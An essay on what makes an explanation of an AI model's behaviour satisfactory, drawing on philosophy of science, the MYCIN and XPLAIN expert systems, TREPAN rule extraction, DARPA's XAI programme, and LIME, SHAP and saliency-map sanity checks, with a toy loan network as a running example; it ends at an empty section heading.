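# What counts as a satisfactory explanation of a learned AI model's behaviour, and in what form

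## What is being asked for when people ask why a model did something?

An explanation of an AI model's behaviour is an account of why the model gave a particular output, or how it arrives at its outputs in general. People have asked computer programs for such explanations since the 1970s, and the explanations matter more as institutions hand more decisions to software. Grimsley, in *Causal and Non-Causal Explanations of Artificial Intelligence*, lists loan applications, parole and the diagnosis of mental health disorders among the uses of AI, and warns that arbitrary or biased decisions may go unchecked without explanations.

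### The numbers inside a learned model

A learned model is a program whose behaviour comes from numbers adjusted on data, called parameters, rather than from rules that a person wrote. The best-known kind is the neural network, which passes its input through a series of layers made up of nodes. Each node multiplies the incoming numbers by its own parameters, adds up the results and a constant, and applies a simple function to the sum, such as one that turns negative values into zero. The numbers that the network computes at a given point for a given input are called the activations at that point. During training, an algorithm repeatedly runs the network on examples with known answers, measures the error and shifts the parameters slightly to reduce it.

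A lender's network, cut down to toy size and with invented numbers, might take three inputs: income and existing debt, both in units of £10,000, and the number of missed payments on record. Its first layer has two nodes:

A = max(0, income − debt)

B = max(0, debt + missed payments − 2)

The last layer computes a score, 2A − 3B, and the lender refuses anyone who scores below zero.

| | Income | Debt | Missed payments | A | B | Score | Result |
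|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The applicant | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | refusal |
| Her neighbour | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | approval |
| The applicant a year ago | 3 | 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | approval |

An intervention is a change to an internal quantity of the model to see what happens to the output. If an engineer sets B to zero for the refused applicant and leaves A alone, the applicant's score rises from −1 to 2 and the refusal becomes an approval.

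Real networks are larger than the toy, with up to billions of parameters, and nobody chose what a node like B should stand for. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) points out that understanding remains elusive even though researchers know a network's parameters exactly, can repeat any experiment perfectly and can intervene at any point. The paper borrows three levels of analysis from Marr (1982): what a system computes and why, the algorithm it uses, and the physical implementation. The full list of parameters belongs to the implementation level, but most people who ask "why?" want an explanation from the other two.

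A complete record of a process can still leave out part of the explanation. Suppose someone traced all of the roughly 6 × 10²³ molecules in a mole of gas as it expanded into a larger container. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation*, the record would still omit a fact that matters to the explanation, which is that a large number of other trajectories would have led to the same final pressure. Similarly, a printout of every multiplication behind a model's refusal of one application would not let anyone see which other applications it would have refused, without running those too.

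Some of the disagreement here is over the word "explanation". In *What is Interpretability?*, Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020) use the example of an 18-layer network that sorts mammograms into four classes of breast density and that agreed with expert assessments 90% of the time in a clinic. They argue that a list of every weight, the architecture and the numbers that encode the image explains the classification, however long the list is, because the classification follows from it. In their view, complexity destroys understanding but not explanation, so people can explain things they do not understand. Many who call for explainable AI would be dissatisfied with such an explanation. Still, the distinction is useful, because an account can be true of a model but too complex for anyone to understand, and one that is both true and easy to understand may be of no use to the person who asked.

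### What the refused applicant may want to know

The applicant who asks "why did you refuse me?" may be asking for a justification, that is, reasons why the refusal was right. The lender would then have to show that people with similar debts and payment records often default, and that it is fair to hold this against her. The arithmetic above does not justify the refusal, because it shows only that the network subtracts three times B. Philosophical theories of explanation mostly leave justification aside, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, and deal with why things happen.

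She may instead want the cause of this one output. Her debt and missed payment together raised B to 1, and the penalty for B outweighed the credit for A. An auditor would more likely want the general mechanism, which covers all applicants, including those for whom B is zero and a missed payment has made no difference. Or the applicant may want only to predict and change the next result. She would get the loan if she reduced her debt to £18,000 or her income rose to £35,000, other things being equal.

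A good answer to one of these questions can be a bad answer to another. If the refusal depended on the applicant's postcode, an exact causal account would make the decision look worse. A loan officer who has watched thousands of decisions may predict the next one well without knowing how the network works. Advice to pay off £2,000 doesn't help the applicant judge whether the lender's policy is defensible.

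### Four accounts of explanation

Philosophers of science have argued since the 1940s about what separates an explanation from a description, and four of their proposals are relevant to learned models.

Hempel and Oppenheim argue in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation* (1948) that explaining an event means deducing it from general laws and the conditions that held beforehand. For example, when someone plunges a mercury thermometer into hot water, the mercury first drops and then rises. The drop follows from the laws of thermal expansion and the fact that the glass heats up first. Hempel and Oppenheim require that the conclusion follow logically from the premises, that the derivation need the laws, that the premises be testable, and that they be true. Such an explanation has the same form as a prediction and differs only in that the event has already happened. In the loan case, the lender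 would have to state the network's formulas and the applicant's three figures, and derive the refusal from them. Anyone with the same premises could have predicted the refusal before she applied.

Deduction is too permissive as a test of explanation. One can deduce the length of a flagpole's shadow from the height of the pole and the angle of the sun, but one can also deduce the height from the shadow and the angle, and the shadow does not explain the height. Similarly, one can deduce that the applicant owes £20,000 from her income, her missed payment and her score of −1, but the score does not explain the debt. A deduction can also include irrelevant premises. The philosopher Wesley Salmon imagined a man who regularly takes birth control pills and does not become pregnant. This follows from the law that no man who regularly takes the pills becomes pregnant, but the pills make no difference.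 A network's parameters also may not be laws at all, since the next round of training will change them.

In the 1984 version of his own account, Salmon proposed that explaining an event means tracing the causal processes and interactions that led to it. A causal process can carry a mark. A scuffed baseball stays scuffed in flight, whereas a distortion in a moving shadow lasts only as long as something keeps producing it. On this view, the lender should give the applicant a trace, a record of the steps from her figures through A and B to the score. But Christopher Hitchcock pointed out in 1995 that a trace does not distinguish what matters from what doesn't. A billiard ball carries both its momentum and a smudge of chalk into a collision, and only the momentum explains where the balls go. Likewise, the values of A and B both reach the applicant's score, and following them does not reveal which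 one led to her rejection.

Later writers in this tradition explain a phenomenon by its mechanism, meaning the organised parts that produce it. They disagree about how much detail the explanation needs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* reports that Carl Craver counts missing detail as a deficiency, while his critics think leaving detail out can improve an explanation. Only the critics' view allows an explanation of a network with billions of parameters to be short enough for a person to read.

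James Woodward's account of explanation centres on separating relevant factors from irrelevant ones. In *Explanation, Invariance, and Intervention* (1997), and more fully in 2003, he argues that an explanation must answer what-if-things-had-been-different questions. Coulomb's law explains the electric field around a long charged wire because it also gives the field for a wire with more charge, or for one twisted into a circle, and shows that it makes no difference whether the wire is copper or iron. The changes must be interventions in a strict sense. An intervention on X may affect Y only through X, and it must not be correlated with Y's other causes. Barometer readings are correlated with storms, but moving the dial by hand does not bring on a storm, so the reading does not explain the storm.

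For the loan, this means stating how the result depends on each factor, and over what range. Suppose the lender refuses tenants more often than homeowners because tenants in its records carry more debt. The toy network has no input for housing, so if the applicant owned her home and everything else stayed the same, her score would still be −1. Her tenancy predicts the refusal without explaining it, as a barometer reading predicts a storm. Woodward's account also removes the worry about laws, since he requires only that a generalisation keep holding under some interventions. Hooke's law explains how a spring behaves within a certain range, even though it fails once the spring breaks. Similarly, the dependence of the score on debt explains this refusal even if the lender retrains the network next month.

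Grimsley argues that causal accounts of deep networks fail because the nodes are too entangled for anyone to change one surgically. This seems to confuse the difficulty of changing a node with the difficulty of interpreting it. Software lets a researcher overwrite a single activation without changing anything computed before it, as with B above, and that meets Woodward's definition. But the researcher may well be unable to say what the activation stands for, or to find a pattern among millions of such changes that a person could state.

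The philosopher Bas van Fraassen (1980) wrote: "An explanation is an answer to a why-question." The person asking has in mind a set of alternatives, called the contrast, and an idea of what sort of information would be relevant. *Explanation's Many Contrasts* illustrates this with the question of why Adam ate the apple, one version of which is why Adam, rather than Satan, ate it. "Because he was hungry" answers some versions but not others. If the refused applicant asks why the lender turned her down and not her neighbour, the answer is the missed payment. If she asks why it turned her down this year and not last year, the answer is the extra £5,000 of debt. Both answers concern the same refusal by the same network, and the lender cannot choose between them without knowing which question she meant.

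Philip Kitcher and Salmon replied in 1987 that van Fraassen put no limit on what may count as relevant, so the positions of the planets could "explain" the time of someone's death. Van Fraassen could answer that current science excludes astrology, but then we are relying on science to determine what is relevant, and his theory of questions adds little. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that the other theories can accept a more modest lesson, that a person's interests fix which fact needs explaining. What explains that fact may still not depend on anyone's interests.

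### Faithful and plausible accounts

An account is faithful if it describes what actually produced the behaviour, and plausible if people find it convincing. An account can be one without being the other. Suppose the lender tells the applicant that she has not been in her job long enough. She may well believe this, since lenders do care about such things, but it is not faithful, because the network has no input for employment. The statement "B was 1 and its weight was −3" is faithful, but almost nobody would find it satisfying.

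In 2017 work that Grimsley discusses, Harrison and colleagues built a system that aims only to give plausible explanations. They recorded people playing the video game *Frogger*, stopping them at intervals to ask them to explain what they had just done. They trained a network on these answers and used it to comment on the moves of another program that played the game. The comments resembled what a human player would have said in the same position, and did not report the playing program's internal states. Harrison and colleagues called them rationalizations and accepted the loss of accuracy in exchange for speed. Grimsley concludes that they show how a move could have come about, whereas a high-stakes decision requires an explanation of how it actually came about. That seems right for the loan, where a reassuring but false reason would lead the applicant to fix the wrong thing.

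Matching the outputs is not enough for faithfulness either. Among people who earn £30,000, have one missed payment and owe between £10,000 and £30,000, the formula 9 − 5 × debt gives exactly the toy network's score, but nothing in it corresponds to A or B. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call such an account behaviourally faithful, and reserve "explanatorily faithful" for one whose intermediate steps match the model's activations layer by layer. Researchers have devised formal tests for versions of this stricter notion. The formula is enough for an applicant who only wants to know how much debt to pay off, provided she stays inside its range.

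Accounts also differ in form, and no form guarantees faithfulness. The most familiar form is a sentence or two in ordinary language. A list of influences gives a number for each input. Near the applicant's figures, the score falls by 5 for every additional £10,000 of debt and by 3 for every missed payment, and rises by 2 for every additional £10,000 of income. Such a list can mislead when applied far from those figures. It predicts a score of 9 if she pays off all her debt, but the network gives 6, because B cannot fall below zero. A causal diagram would have arrows from income and debt to A, from debt and missed payments to B, and from both nodes to the score. A program lists the steps in a form that someone can run, and a formula such as 9 − 5 × debt puts them in one line.

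A proof shows that a claim holds for a whole class of inputs. For any applicant with an income of at least £35,000, debts of at most £20,000 and no more than one missed payment, A is at least 1.5 and B is at most 1. The score is therefore at least 3 − 3 = 0, so the lender approves every such application.

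## Why did expert systems' explanations in English fall short?

The expert systems of the 1970s already gave explanations in English. An expert system is a program that gives advice by applying rules written by specialists and programmers. One of the earliest, MYCIN, came from Stanford University and advised doctors on which bacteria were causing an infection and which drugs to prescribe. A doctor could interrupt it by typing WHY or HOW, and it would print an answer in English. The answers described the program's steps correctly but were little help to a medical student who wanted to know why the steps were right.

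### How MYCIN answered WHY and HOW

MYCIN's medical knowledge consisted mainly of if-then rules. Under Rule 9, for example, if an organism was round and gram-negative (a result of a standard staining test), the program concluded with a certainty of 0.8 that it was Neisseria. The program worked backward from a goal to the facts needed to reach it, a method called backward chaining. To identify an organism, it collected the rules with conclusions about identity and checked their conditions. If a condition was still unknown, finding it out became a new goal, and the program looked up further rules or asked the doctor.

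*Methods for Generating Explanations* (Scott, Clancey and colleagues) describes how the program recorded this search in a "history tree". Each node held a goal, the questions and rules the program had tried for that goal, and the reason any rule had failed. When a rule's condition led to a new goal, the program placed it below the old one. The doctor could type WHY to move up the tree, towards the purpose of a question, or HOW to move down, towards the evidence for a conclusion.

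In one consultation, MYCIN's fifteenth question was whether the patient had caught the infection in hospital. The doctor typed WHY, and MYCIN printed Rule 37, the rule it was trying to apply, separating the conditions it had already established from the one still open. It had established that the organism was gram-negative, rod-shaped and able to live with or without oxygen. If the patient had caught the infection outside hospital, there would be strong evidence (0.8) that the organism belonged to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family that includes E. coli. The doctor typed WHY again, and MYCIN replied that it needed the family to work out the organism's identity, using Rule 3. When the doctor asked HOW it had established two of the earlier conditions, MYCIN cited Rule 27 for the point about oxygen and, for the staining result, printed "You said so" with the number of the question the doctor had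 answered.

The program could print these explanations without understanding English because programmers built the rules from a library of 60 standard components, each with a fill-in-the-blank sentence template. In Rule 9, the code (SAME CNTXT MORPH COCCUS) became "The morphology of the organism is coccus". Programmers could add a rule made from the same components without writing new text for it.

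These answers were faithful, because the rules on the screen were the ones the program was running. A language model's chain of thought, the text it writes as its reasoning before it answers, is not guaranteed to be faithful. MYCIN's answers also met part of Woodward's requirement that an explanation cover what would have happened otherwise. For example, Rule 37 would not have applied if the patient had caught the infection in hospital. However, the explanation routines never read the code that decided which rule to try next. Programmers had built their own knowledge of that code into the routines, so a later change to the code could have made some explanations false.

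### What people wanted explanations for

Explanations were first used for debugging. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a chapter in a 1984 book on MYCIN, Edward Shortliffe added a command called RULE that displayed the current rule in the programming language Lisp. His group then realised that an English version would partly justify the program's questions to a doctor. In 1973 Gorry, who had worked on a kidney disease program at MIT, argued that experts could not use and improve such a program directly unless it explained its reasons in terms they understood. His argument greatly influenced the Stanford group. Randall Davis turned RULE into WHY and added HOW as he began work on TEIRESIAS, a program for acquiring knowledge from experts. An expert who disagreed with a conclusion could use these commands to trace the reasoning back to the faulty rule.

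The chapter also lists education, acceptance and persuasion as reasons for wanting explanations. Doctors are morally and legally responsible for a treatment even if a program recommended it, so they need to understand the recommendation well enough to endorse it.

In *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes*, Teach and Shortliffe asked doctors what they would demand of a computer consultant. Of the 146 respondents, 85 had registered for a 1980 Stanford course on medical computing, and 61 were Stanford faculty and affiliated doctors who had not. The doctors rated 15 possible requirements from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree). The ability to explain diagnoses and treatment decisions came first, averaging 1.42, ahead of being available at any time and place, at 1.14. Never making an incorrect diagnosis came 14th, at −0.45.

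Doctors could reject the demand that a program never make a mistake, which no human consultant meets, and still want it to be very accurate. The survey therefore doesn't show that they cared more about explanation than accuracy. The sample was also narrow. Only 41% of the doctors approached outside the course returned the questionnaire, and most respondents had some academic connection. Teach and Shortliffe saw no reason to expect markedly different results from a national survey, but accepted that they could not generalise with certainty.

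They recommended that a system justify its advice in terms that are "understandable and persuasive". A false explanation can be both.

### What the rules left out

The trouble became clear when William Clancey, a member of the MYCIN group, built GUIDON, a program that used MYCIN's rules to tutor medical students. He had assumed that rules from experts would make sense to learners. In *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, he reports his surprise at how little MYCIN's explanations could help a student.

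Clancey's main example is a rule against giving the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight. If a student asks why the program has ruled out the drug, the trace contains only the rule and the child's age. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, Clancey (1993) recalls writing an essay in 1975 about why this rule was so hard to understand. He knew what all the words meant but could not see why the rule was correct.

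MYCIN's rule against giving tetracycline to young children leaves out the causes behind it. Tetracycline binds to growing bones and permanently discolours the teeth, which people regard as a harm. MYCIN could apply the rule perfectly without this knowledge, but a doctor sometimes needs it. Suppose a six-year-old has a life-threatening infection and no other drug works. A doctor who knows that the risk is stained teeth will probably prescribe tetracycline anyway, but someone who knows only the rule can't judge whether the harm it prevents is worse than leaving the infection untreated.

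MYCIN also lacked what Clancey calls structure, the relations among its concepts. Discoloured teeth, nausea, diarrhoea and sensitivity to light are all undesirable changes to the body, and most rules against particular drugs refer to such changes. A student who sees this pattern can make sense of many rules at once. But MYCIN did not group these changes together, and its knowledge base did not even state that E. coli is a bacterium.

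The explanations also left out strategy, the plan for deciding what to consider first. This gap is easier to see in rules longer than the tetracycline rule, which has only one condition. One such rule requires that the patient be over 17 and an alcoholic. The age condition is there to spare the doctor a pointless question, because people assume that a child is not an alcoholic. The printed rule presents both conditions in the same way, even though the age condition is not medical evidence.

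The order of the rules raised a similar problem, since MYCIN tried them in the order people had entered them. If a student asks why the program considered alcoholism before steroids, the faithful answer may be that Rule 535 has a lower number than Rule 543, but the student learns nothing about medicine from that.

The numbers were also hard to interpret. Clancey notes that the certainty factors in rules about causes mixed the probability of a diagnosis with the importance of not overlooking it. A doctor who saw 0.4 next to E. coli could not tell how much of the number reflected the danger of missing the infection.

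When Clancey's group asked physicians to justify rules that they believed and followed, the physicians very often couldn't, or answered slowly and tentatively, so these shortcomings weren't all due to careless programming. The steps from tetracycline to stained teeth are the same for every child, so an experienced doctor doesn't need to go through them each time. Davis had already pointed out in 1976 that MYCIN lacked the knowledge to answer other kinds of WHY question.

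Even when the causes are available, the explainer has to decide how many to include. An explanation of the tetracycline rule could go as far as the theory of chemical bonds. Clancey suggests that people are satisfied once an explanation reaches something they already know. That seems right, but an explanation that satisfies people may still be false. For example, medical students long learned that bacteria eat glucose, which helped them remember that low glucose in the spinal fluid is a sign of bacterial meningitis. Clancey reports that biologists have discredited this explanation, though it is still a useful memory aid.

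### Programs that kept a record of their own design

Swartout (1983), in *XPLAIN*, compares a program that can trace its steps but not justify them to a cook who follows a recipe without knowing what the baking powder is for. The people who write an expert system usually know the reasons for its steps, but they leave those reasons out of the code because the program runs correctly without them. Swartout had a second program write the expert system and store its reasons as it went.

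Swartout tested the idea on a program that advised doctors on doses of digitalis, a heart drug that is poisonous in slightly larger amounts. An older version could already print its steps in English. For a patient with an underactive thyroid, it printed that it had added the condition to some lists, removed it from another and set a "factor of reduction" to 0.67, but it printed no plain statement that it was about to lower the dose. Much of this output was the program's record-keeping, which Swartout thought was more likely to confuse doctors than enlighten them. When medical students and fellows tried the advisor in 1979, they also asked for reasons, such as why it recommended a temporary reduction.

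XPLAIN drew on two stores of knowledge. The domain model contained facts about causes, for example that low potassium, high calcium and digitalis each make it more likely that other parts of the heart will take over from its natural pacemaker, which can lead to a fatal disturbance of rhythm. The domain principles were general methods. One was to check for any finding that adds to a drug's dangerous effects, and to reduce the dose if the patient has it.

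The program-writing part of XPLAIN started from the goal of administering digitalis and broke it into smaller goals, one of which was to anticipate poisoning. It then searched the domain model for findings that fitted the principle. It found low potassium and high calcium, and for each it wrote a step that checked the patient and adjusted the dose. It continued until every goal had become a basic operation, such as multiplying two numbers, and saved the whole derivation. When a user typed "why?" at the question about potassium, XPLAIN used the saved derivation to print the causal chain from low potassium to the lower dose. At the next question, about calcium, it gave a shorter answer noting the similarity to potassium.

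This justification is faithful to the program's design, because XPLAIN derived the step from those facts. But where the advisor needed numerical weights, the developer supplied them, so XPLAIN could apparently justify lowering the dose but not the size of the reduction. The method also works only if someone can state the causes. According to Clancey, most of MYCIN's causal rules concerned medical complications that are hard to express as bodily processes, and XPLAIN would have had less causal knowledge to use there.

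The Explainable Expert Systems project at the University of Southern California took the idea further. It was funded by DARPA, the American defence research agency that would start a programme on explainable AI in 2017. In *Explainable Expert Systems*, Paris criticises earlier systems for mixing different kinds of knowledge in the same rules, keeping no record of their design and being unable to hold a conversation about their explanations. One of the project's prototypes advised programmers on improving their Lisp code. An ordinary expert system might have contained only a rule to replace the command setq with setf. The project's framework instead derived this advice from a general principle about making programs easier to maintain and the fact that setf has more uses. Paris admits that some programmers would reject the advice, and argues that they especially need to see the reason. A justification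 can be faithful to the system's reasoning and still be a bad argument, but a programmer who sees it can decide whether to accept it.

The project also tried to make its explanations easier to follow without making them less faithful. *Requirements for an expert system explanation facility* (Moore and Paris, 1991) lists fidelity as the first requirement, meaning that an explanation should come directly from the knowledge the system used to solve the problem. Their system could still choose what to include. It added a definition if its record of the user suggested that a term was unfamiliar, and it could take account of what it had already printed when answering follow-up questions.

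### Explanations that departed from the trace

In *Reconstructive Explanation* (1989), Wick and Thompson let explanations depart further from the program's own steps. They argued that existing explanations were little more than traces, and suited the engineers who maintained a system better than the people who used it. In their view, an effective explanation often has to reorganise the line of reasoning substantially and add further knowledge to support the result. They gave this task to a separate problem-solving program, and developed the approach in *Reconstructive expert system explanation* (1992).

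In *Reconstructive Integrated Explanation of Lathe Production Plans*, Kühn and Birk (1993) designed an explainer for manufacturing plans that reconstructed possible lines of reasoning instead of relying on the planning program's trace. This gives up faithfulness to make the explanation intelligible, because a possible line of reasoning shows how the program could have reached its result, not necessarily how it did. Grimsley criticised the *Frogger* commentary for the same reason.

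If someone had typed 18 instead of 8 into the tetracycline rule, MYCIN would withhold the drug from a 15-year-old, and its trace would show the wrong number. A reconstructive explainer would start from the conclusion and search for medical support. It might give the explanation that tetracycline can make the skin sensitive to sunlight. This would be true of the drug and easy for a doctor to understand, but it would not be why MYCIN withheld it, and the typing error would remain.

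A reconstructed explanation can still be useful. A doctor deciding whether to follow a piece of advice may need only a sound argument for it, and can check the argument without knowing how the program reached its conclusion. Clancey observes that experts themselves tend to diagnose from loose associations between symptoms and diseases, and use a causal story afterwards to check that everything fits. He wrote a program that explained MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules for bacterial meningitis in this way, as steps in a general story of how an infection enters the body and spreads, although MYCIN itself did not reason about how the bacteria got in. Such an account is useful as a justification, as long as nobody mistakes it for a record of the program's reasoning, which an engineer looking for a fault would need.

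Later user studies point to a similar division. Darlington, in *Using Explanation Facilities in Healthcare Expert Systems*, cites Ye and Johnson (1995), who found that justification improved users' attitudes more than other types of explanation did. He also cites Arnold and colleagues (2006), who found that experts tended to prefer traces and were more likely than novices to use explanations to settle disagreements with the system. Wick and Thompson may therefore have underrated the trace's value to expert users. The finding on attitudes also gives designers a reason to prefer explanations that users find convincing, whether or not they are faithful.

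### Knowledge that people had already put into words

All these programs could give explanations in English because people had put the knowledge into words beforehand. MYCIN could print a sentence about the shape of an organism because a programmer had made shape one of its concepts and attached an English phrase to it. Swartout warned that explanations taken from code make sense only if the names in the code mean something to the user. XPLAIN needed people to write down the causes and general principles, and a reconstructive explainer needed a further store of medical or engineering knowledge. Even the knowledge missing from the tetracycline rule was of a kind that a doctor could look up and type in.

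Clancey labelled his printout of the rules "What Mycin Knows", but later decided that "Our representations of what Drs. Shortliffe, Blum, and Yu know" would have been more accurate. Experts like these don't supply the representations in a learned network, so a programmer would not know what to write in a template for the lender's node B.

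## What changed when behaviour was learned instead of programmed?

Training a neural network produces parameters rather than rules, so researchers who wanted explanations like MYCIN's had to construct the rules afterwards. These are called post-hoc explanations, because a separate method produces them for a model that was not designed to be understood.

### Rules extracted from networks

By the mid-1990s there were enough methods for extracting rules from trained networks to warrant a survey. Andrews, Diederich and Tickle (1995), in *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules*, warned that trained networks might not realise their full potential without some means of explaining their behaviour. *The truth is in there* (1997) distinguished between explaining how a network reaches one decision and explaining everything it has learned. An explanation of one decision is enough for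 a refused loan applicant, but not for the lender's auditor, who needs to know how the network treats all applicants.

Craven and Shavlik's program TREPAN, described in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, treats the network as a black box it can query. It builds a decision tree, a branching series of questions that ends in a classification. TREPAN first runs the network on the training examples and replaces their labels with the network's predictions. It then finds the question that best separates the predicted classes, splits the examples on it, and repeats this on each branch.

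Ordinary tree-building programs run short of examples towards the ends of the branches. TREPAN generates more by drawing random values that fit the questions already asked on that branch, and it uses the network to classify these new examples. To choose which branch to extend, it multiplies the share of inputs that reach the branch by the rate at which the tree and the network disagree there. In the tests, it stopped at 15 questions.

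Craven and Shavlik measured fidelity, the share of inputs on which the extracted rules give the same answer as the network. This differs from accuracy, which is the share of answers that are correct. Moore and Paris used "fidelity" more broadly for expert systems.

| Task | Network's accuracy | Accuracy of a tree grown directly from the data | TREPAN's accuracy | TREPAN's fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
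| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% |
| Promoters (a type of DNA sequence) | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% |
| Congressional voting | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% |

TREPAN's trees were more accurate than the directly grown ones on every task, and usually about as easy to read, judging by the number of questions and symbols in them. *Am I Building a White Box Agent* points out that accuracy is what matters if developers plan to replace the network with the rules. To explain the network, they need fidelity, but even rules with high fidelity may not describe the network's mechanism.

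Suppose the lender tests the rule "refuse anyone with a missed payment" on 100 applicants who all earn £30,000. Of these, 56 owe £20,000 and have no missed payments, and the toy network scores them 2 and approves them. Another 40 owe £20,000 and have one missed payment, and the network scores them −1 and refuses them. The last four owe £15,000 and have one missed payment, and the network scores them 1.5 and approves them. The rule agrees with the network on 96 of the 100 applicants, so its fidelity is 96%. Without the last four, it would have been 100%.

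However, the rule leaves out income and debt, and a missed payment alone is not enough to make the network refuse an applicant. If all 100 applicants reduced their debts to £10,000, each would score 4 and the network would approve them all. The rule would still predict refusal for 44 of them, so its fidelity would fall to 56%, even though neither the rule nor the network had changed.

### DARPA's explainable AI programme

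Neural networks became much more capable in the 2010s but no easier to explain. In August 2016 DARPA invited bids for a research programme on this problem. Gunning (2016), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, listed the questions users would have about an AI system: why it did something, why it didn't do something else, when it succeeds or fails, when to trust it and how to correct an error. The programme was for people who depend on a system's output, such as an analyst searching video or an operator directing drones.

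Gunning proposed three approaches. Researchers could design models with a more interpretable structure, modify deep networks to learn explainable features, or infer an explainable approximation from any model treated as a black box. He called the last approach model induction. Gunning and Aha give LIME as an example in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, but TREPAN had already worked this way in the 1990s.

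The planned measures of success were users' satisfaction, understanding of the system, task performance, trust, and ability to correct errors. None of these measures directly compared an explanation with the computation behind it, though a user's ability to predict what the system will do next is some indirect evidence that its explanations are faithful.

Eleven teams began developing systems in May 2017, and a twelfth studied the psychology of explanation. DARPA wanted the psychology team to build a computational model of explanation and test its predictions. This proved too difficult, so the team produced descriptive models instead. DARPA also dropped its plan to test every system on common problems, in favour of studies across many fields.

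About 12,700 people took part in the programme's user studies. Turek reports in *Explainable AI (XAI)* that users preferred systems that explained their decisions, but that explanations improved performance only on tasks difficult enough for them to help. Explanations were more helpful when the AI was wrong, but the effort of interpreting them could make users perform worse. The programme found no form of explanation that suited everyone.

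It did find evidence against its assumption that more explainable models must be less accurate. One technique from Berkeley compared the evidence behind a network's decision with the evidence the network had relied on in training. The technique raised accuracy on a set of bird photographs from 82.3% to 85.0%.

Clancey (2019) thought the programme treated explanation too much like a module that developers could add to a finished system. He argued that what counts as explainable depends on what the user is doing and how much time there is. He pointed out that an explanation module would not have prevented the Boeing 737 Max 8 crashes, which he blamed on inadequate design, certification and training.

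### LIME and SHAP on one refused loan

LIME (2016) and SHAP (2017) both produce a list of influences. They need only the model's inputs and outputs, so they work on almost any model.

For the refused applicant, who earns £30,000, owes £20,000 and has one missed payment, LIME would work as follows:

1. Make many altered copies of her application.
2. Run the network on each copy and record the score.
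3. Give more weight to the copies that are closest to her real application.
4. Fit a simple linear formula to the scores, and report its coefficients as the explanation.

As long as A and B are above zero in all the copies, the coefficients equal the influences already given for her figures: 2 for income, −5 for debt and −3 for missed payments.

The answer can change if the copies differ more from the original. Suppose LIME varies only the debt. Debts of £15,000, £20,000 and £25,000 give scores of 1.5, −1 and −3.5, so the score falls by 5 for every £10,000. Debts of £0, £20,000 and £40,000 give scores of 6, −1 and −9, and the best-fitting line falls by 3.75 for every £10,000. Someone has to decide how much the copies should differ from the original, and the applicant will probably never hear about that decision.

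SHAP instead takes the gap between the applicant's score and a reference score and divides it among the inputs. It uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a team's winnings among its members. If the reference is someone who earns £40,000, owes £10,000 and has no missed payments, the reference score is 6, which leaves a gap of 7 points to explain.

SHAP replaces the reference figures with the applicant's, one at a time, and records each change in the score. These changes depend on the order of replacement. The missed payment lowers the score by 3 points if it comes after the extra debt, but does not change the score if it comes before, because B is still zero. SHAP therefore averages each figure's change over all six possible orders.

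| | Income | Debt | Missed payment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debt changes before missed payment (three orders) | −2 | −2 | −3 | −7 |
| Missed payment changes before debt (three orders) | −2 | −5 | 0 | −7 |
| Average, which SHAP reports | −2 | −3.5 | −1.5 | −7 |

With three inputs, this takes eight runs of the network. With 30, it would take about a billion, so SHAP usually estimates the averages.

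SHAP's reference is a version of van Fraassen's contrast, so the SHAP values would change if the applicant were compared with her neighbour or with herself a year ago. A lender who reports the values without naming the reference leaves out part of the question they answer.

LIME gives the missed payment a weight of −3 and SHAP gives it −1.5. Both figures are correct, but they measure different things. Neither list includes A or B, or shows that one missed payment would not have counted against the applicant if she had owed £10,000.

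Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, note that LIME has helped people judge which of two classifiers is better, but argue that such methods can't predict how a model will behave in new situations. Their example is CLIP, an image model that classified an apple as a phone when someone stuck a label reading "phone" on it. Highlighting the label would show that it mattered, but not why the model relied on the label instead of the fruit. Researchers found a better explanation inside the network, where some neurons responded to both images and text.

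### Image explanations that barely depended on the network

For image models, the list of influences is a saliency map, a picture that highlights the pixels that supposedly mattered most. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether these maps depended on what the network had learned. In networks including Inception v3, which recognises objects in photographs, they replaced the learned weights with random ones, layer by layer, starting from the output. This destroys what the network has learned, so a faithful map should change a great deal.

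The simplest maps, which show how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly, passed the test. Guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative values on the way back through the network, failed because its maps stayed almost the same even when all the weights were random. Two other methods, including integrated gradients, gave mixed results. The outline of a bird remained visible in their maps, but the signs, which show whether a pixel counted for or against the classification, no longer matched those in the original maps.

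In another test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images. The networks memorised the wrong labels, reaching over 95% accuracy on the training images, but did no better than chance on new ones. Guided backpropagation still marked most of the digit as relevant for a network trained on handwritten digits with shuffled labels. A simple edge detector, which traces outlines without using a network, produced pictures strikingly similar to some of the saliency maps. The maps were plausible because people expect a network to classify a picture of a bird by its bird-shaped part.

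*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the results depend on the task. When images contained several objects and only one determined the label, guided backpropagation highlighted that object and gave clearly different maps for a random network, so it passed. This makes it hard to reject the method altogether based on the 2018 results, but those results still show that a convincing map is not evidence of faithfulness.

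Researchers still use both the maps and the test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), for example, randomises the weights of its own image model to check that the saliency maps change. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) describe training a model first and explaining it afterwards as the standard approach, and count SHAP among its tools. They consider these tools useful, but object that the models were not trained to be explained this way. The team, which includes Julius Adebayo, works for Guide Labs, a company developing an alternative.

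### Models built to need no separate explanation

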